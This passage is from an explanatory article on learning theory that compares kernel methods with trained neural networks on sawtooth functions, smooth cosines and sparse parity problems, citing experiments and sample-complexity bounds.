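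The exponent in this claim is too large. The proof applies a lower bound for the hardest function of a given kernel norm to the sawtooth, which is easier to learn. Reflected onto the circle, the sawtooth has 2ᴸ teeth, and a few noise-free samples on each tooth are enough to trace it. With noise of variance σ², a squared error of ε² requires on the order of 2ᴸσ²/ε³ samples, by the earlier balance of bias and variance. At the theorem's noise level, σ² of order L², the ratio at 12 layers is about 28 instead of 810, leaving out constants. The gap is still exponential in the depth, because with far fewer samples than teeth, the kernel's prediction misses most of the teeth.

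The floor also describes the best conceivable method, and no trained network came near it. Ganguli and Constantinescu tried deeper and wider networks, residual connections, normalisation, smooth activations, several optimisers and initialisation at the exact solution's weights. For five or more layers, every run ended at a test loss of about 1/12, the error of always predicting the average. A sawtooth of eight layers has 256 teeth around the circle, so 5,000 noise-free samples would put about 20 on each tooth. That should be enough for the kernel, which may well beat the trained network on this target.

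Smooth targets showed no growing gap between the network and the kernel. A network with 2,048 neurons and the kernel both quickly learned cosines of the first five frequencies. At the lowest frequency with 50 examples, the network had an error of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the kernel 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. With 5,000 examples, the kernel had the lower error, about 10⁻¹¹ compared with 10⁻⁷ for the network.

### Parities

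Ganguli and Constantinescu therefore tested the separation on sparse parities, which gradient descent can learn. The inputs are vectors of d random signs and the target is the product of k of them, so k = 2 is the XOR problem again. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons and compared it with ridge regression using the kernel of a depth-4 network. The table shows the median test error of three runs. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

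| d | k | Examples | Possible products of k coordinates | Kernel error | Network error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 4,060 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 4,060 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 27,405 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 27,405 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 19,600 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 230,300 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

The target is simple in that about 15 noise-free examples are enough to identify it among 27,405 products, since each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates. The kernel gives every product of k coordinates the same eigenvalue and has to estimate all their coefficients.

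According to the paper, the kernel needs on the order of dᵏ examples, which is 810,000 for d = 30 and k = 4. The number of possible products is a better guide, because it is the number of coefficients to estimate. The kernel's error first falls clearly below 1 in the row where the examples outnumber the products. For k = 4, the experiments stop at about a third as many examples as there are products. At 10,000 examples, the errors of the two methods differ by a factor of more than a million, but the sample sizes they need may differ by a factor of ten or so.

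### Large bounds and successful networks

None of these results contradicts the kernel theorems, which give upper limits on the test error. A large limit leaves open how well the network does. For noisy 2-XOR with d = 50 and n = 10,000 examples, the leading term of Arora and colleagues' bound can be as large as 5(d − 1)/√n ≈ 2.5, which guarantees nothing. Glasgow's theorem shows that a network can learn a near-identical problem from roughly d examples when training moves its weights far enough, and the kernel theorems don't apply to such training.

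The lower bounds of Wei and colleagues and of Ghorbani and colleagues show that networks fail when they stay in the kernel regime. With d² examples or fewer, a very wide network trained near initialisation on noisy 2-XOR has the same constant error as the kernel. A large kernel norm therefore signals a possible problem with training in the kernel regime, and changing the initial scale or adding weight decay can remove the problem without changing the architecture.

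How often this matters in practice depends on the data. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues described the experimental evidence, including the image experiments of Chizat and colleagues, as mixed. Ganguli and Constantinescu argue that networks do better than kernels mainly on hierarchical or compositional tasks, and that kernels are close to optimal on smooth targets.
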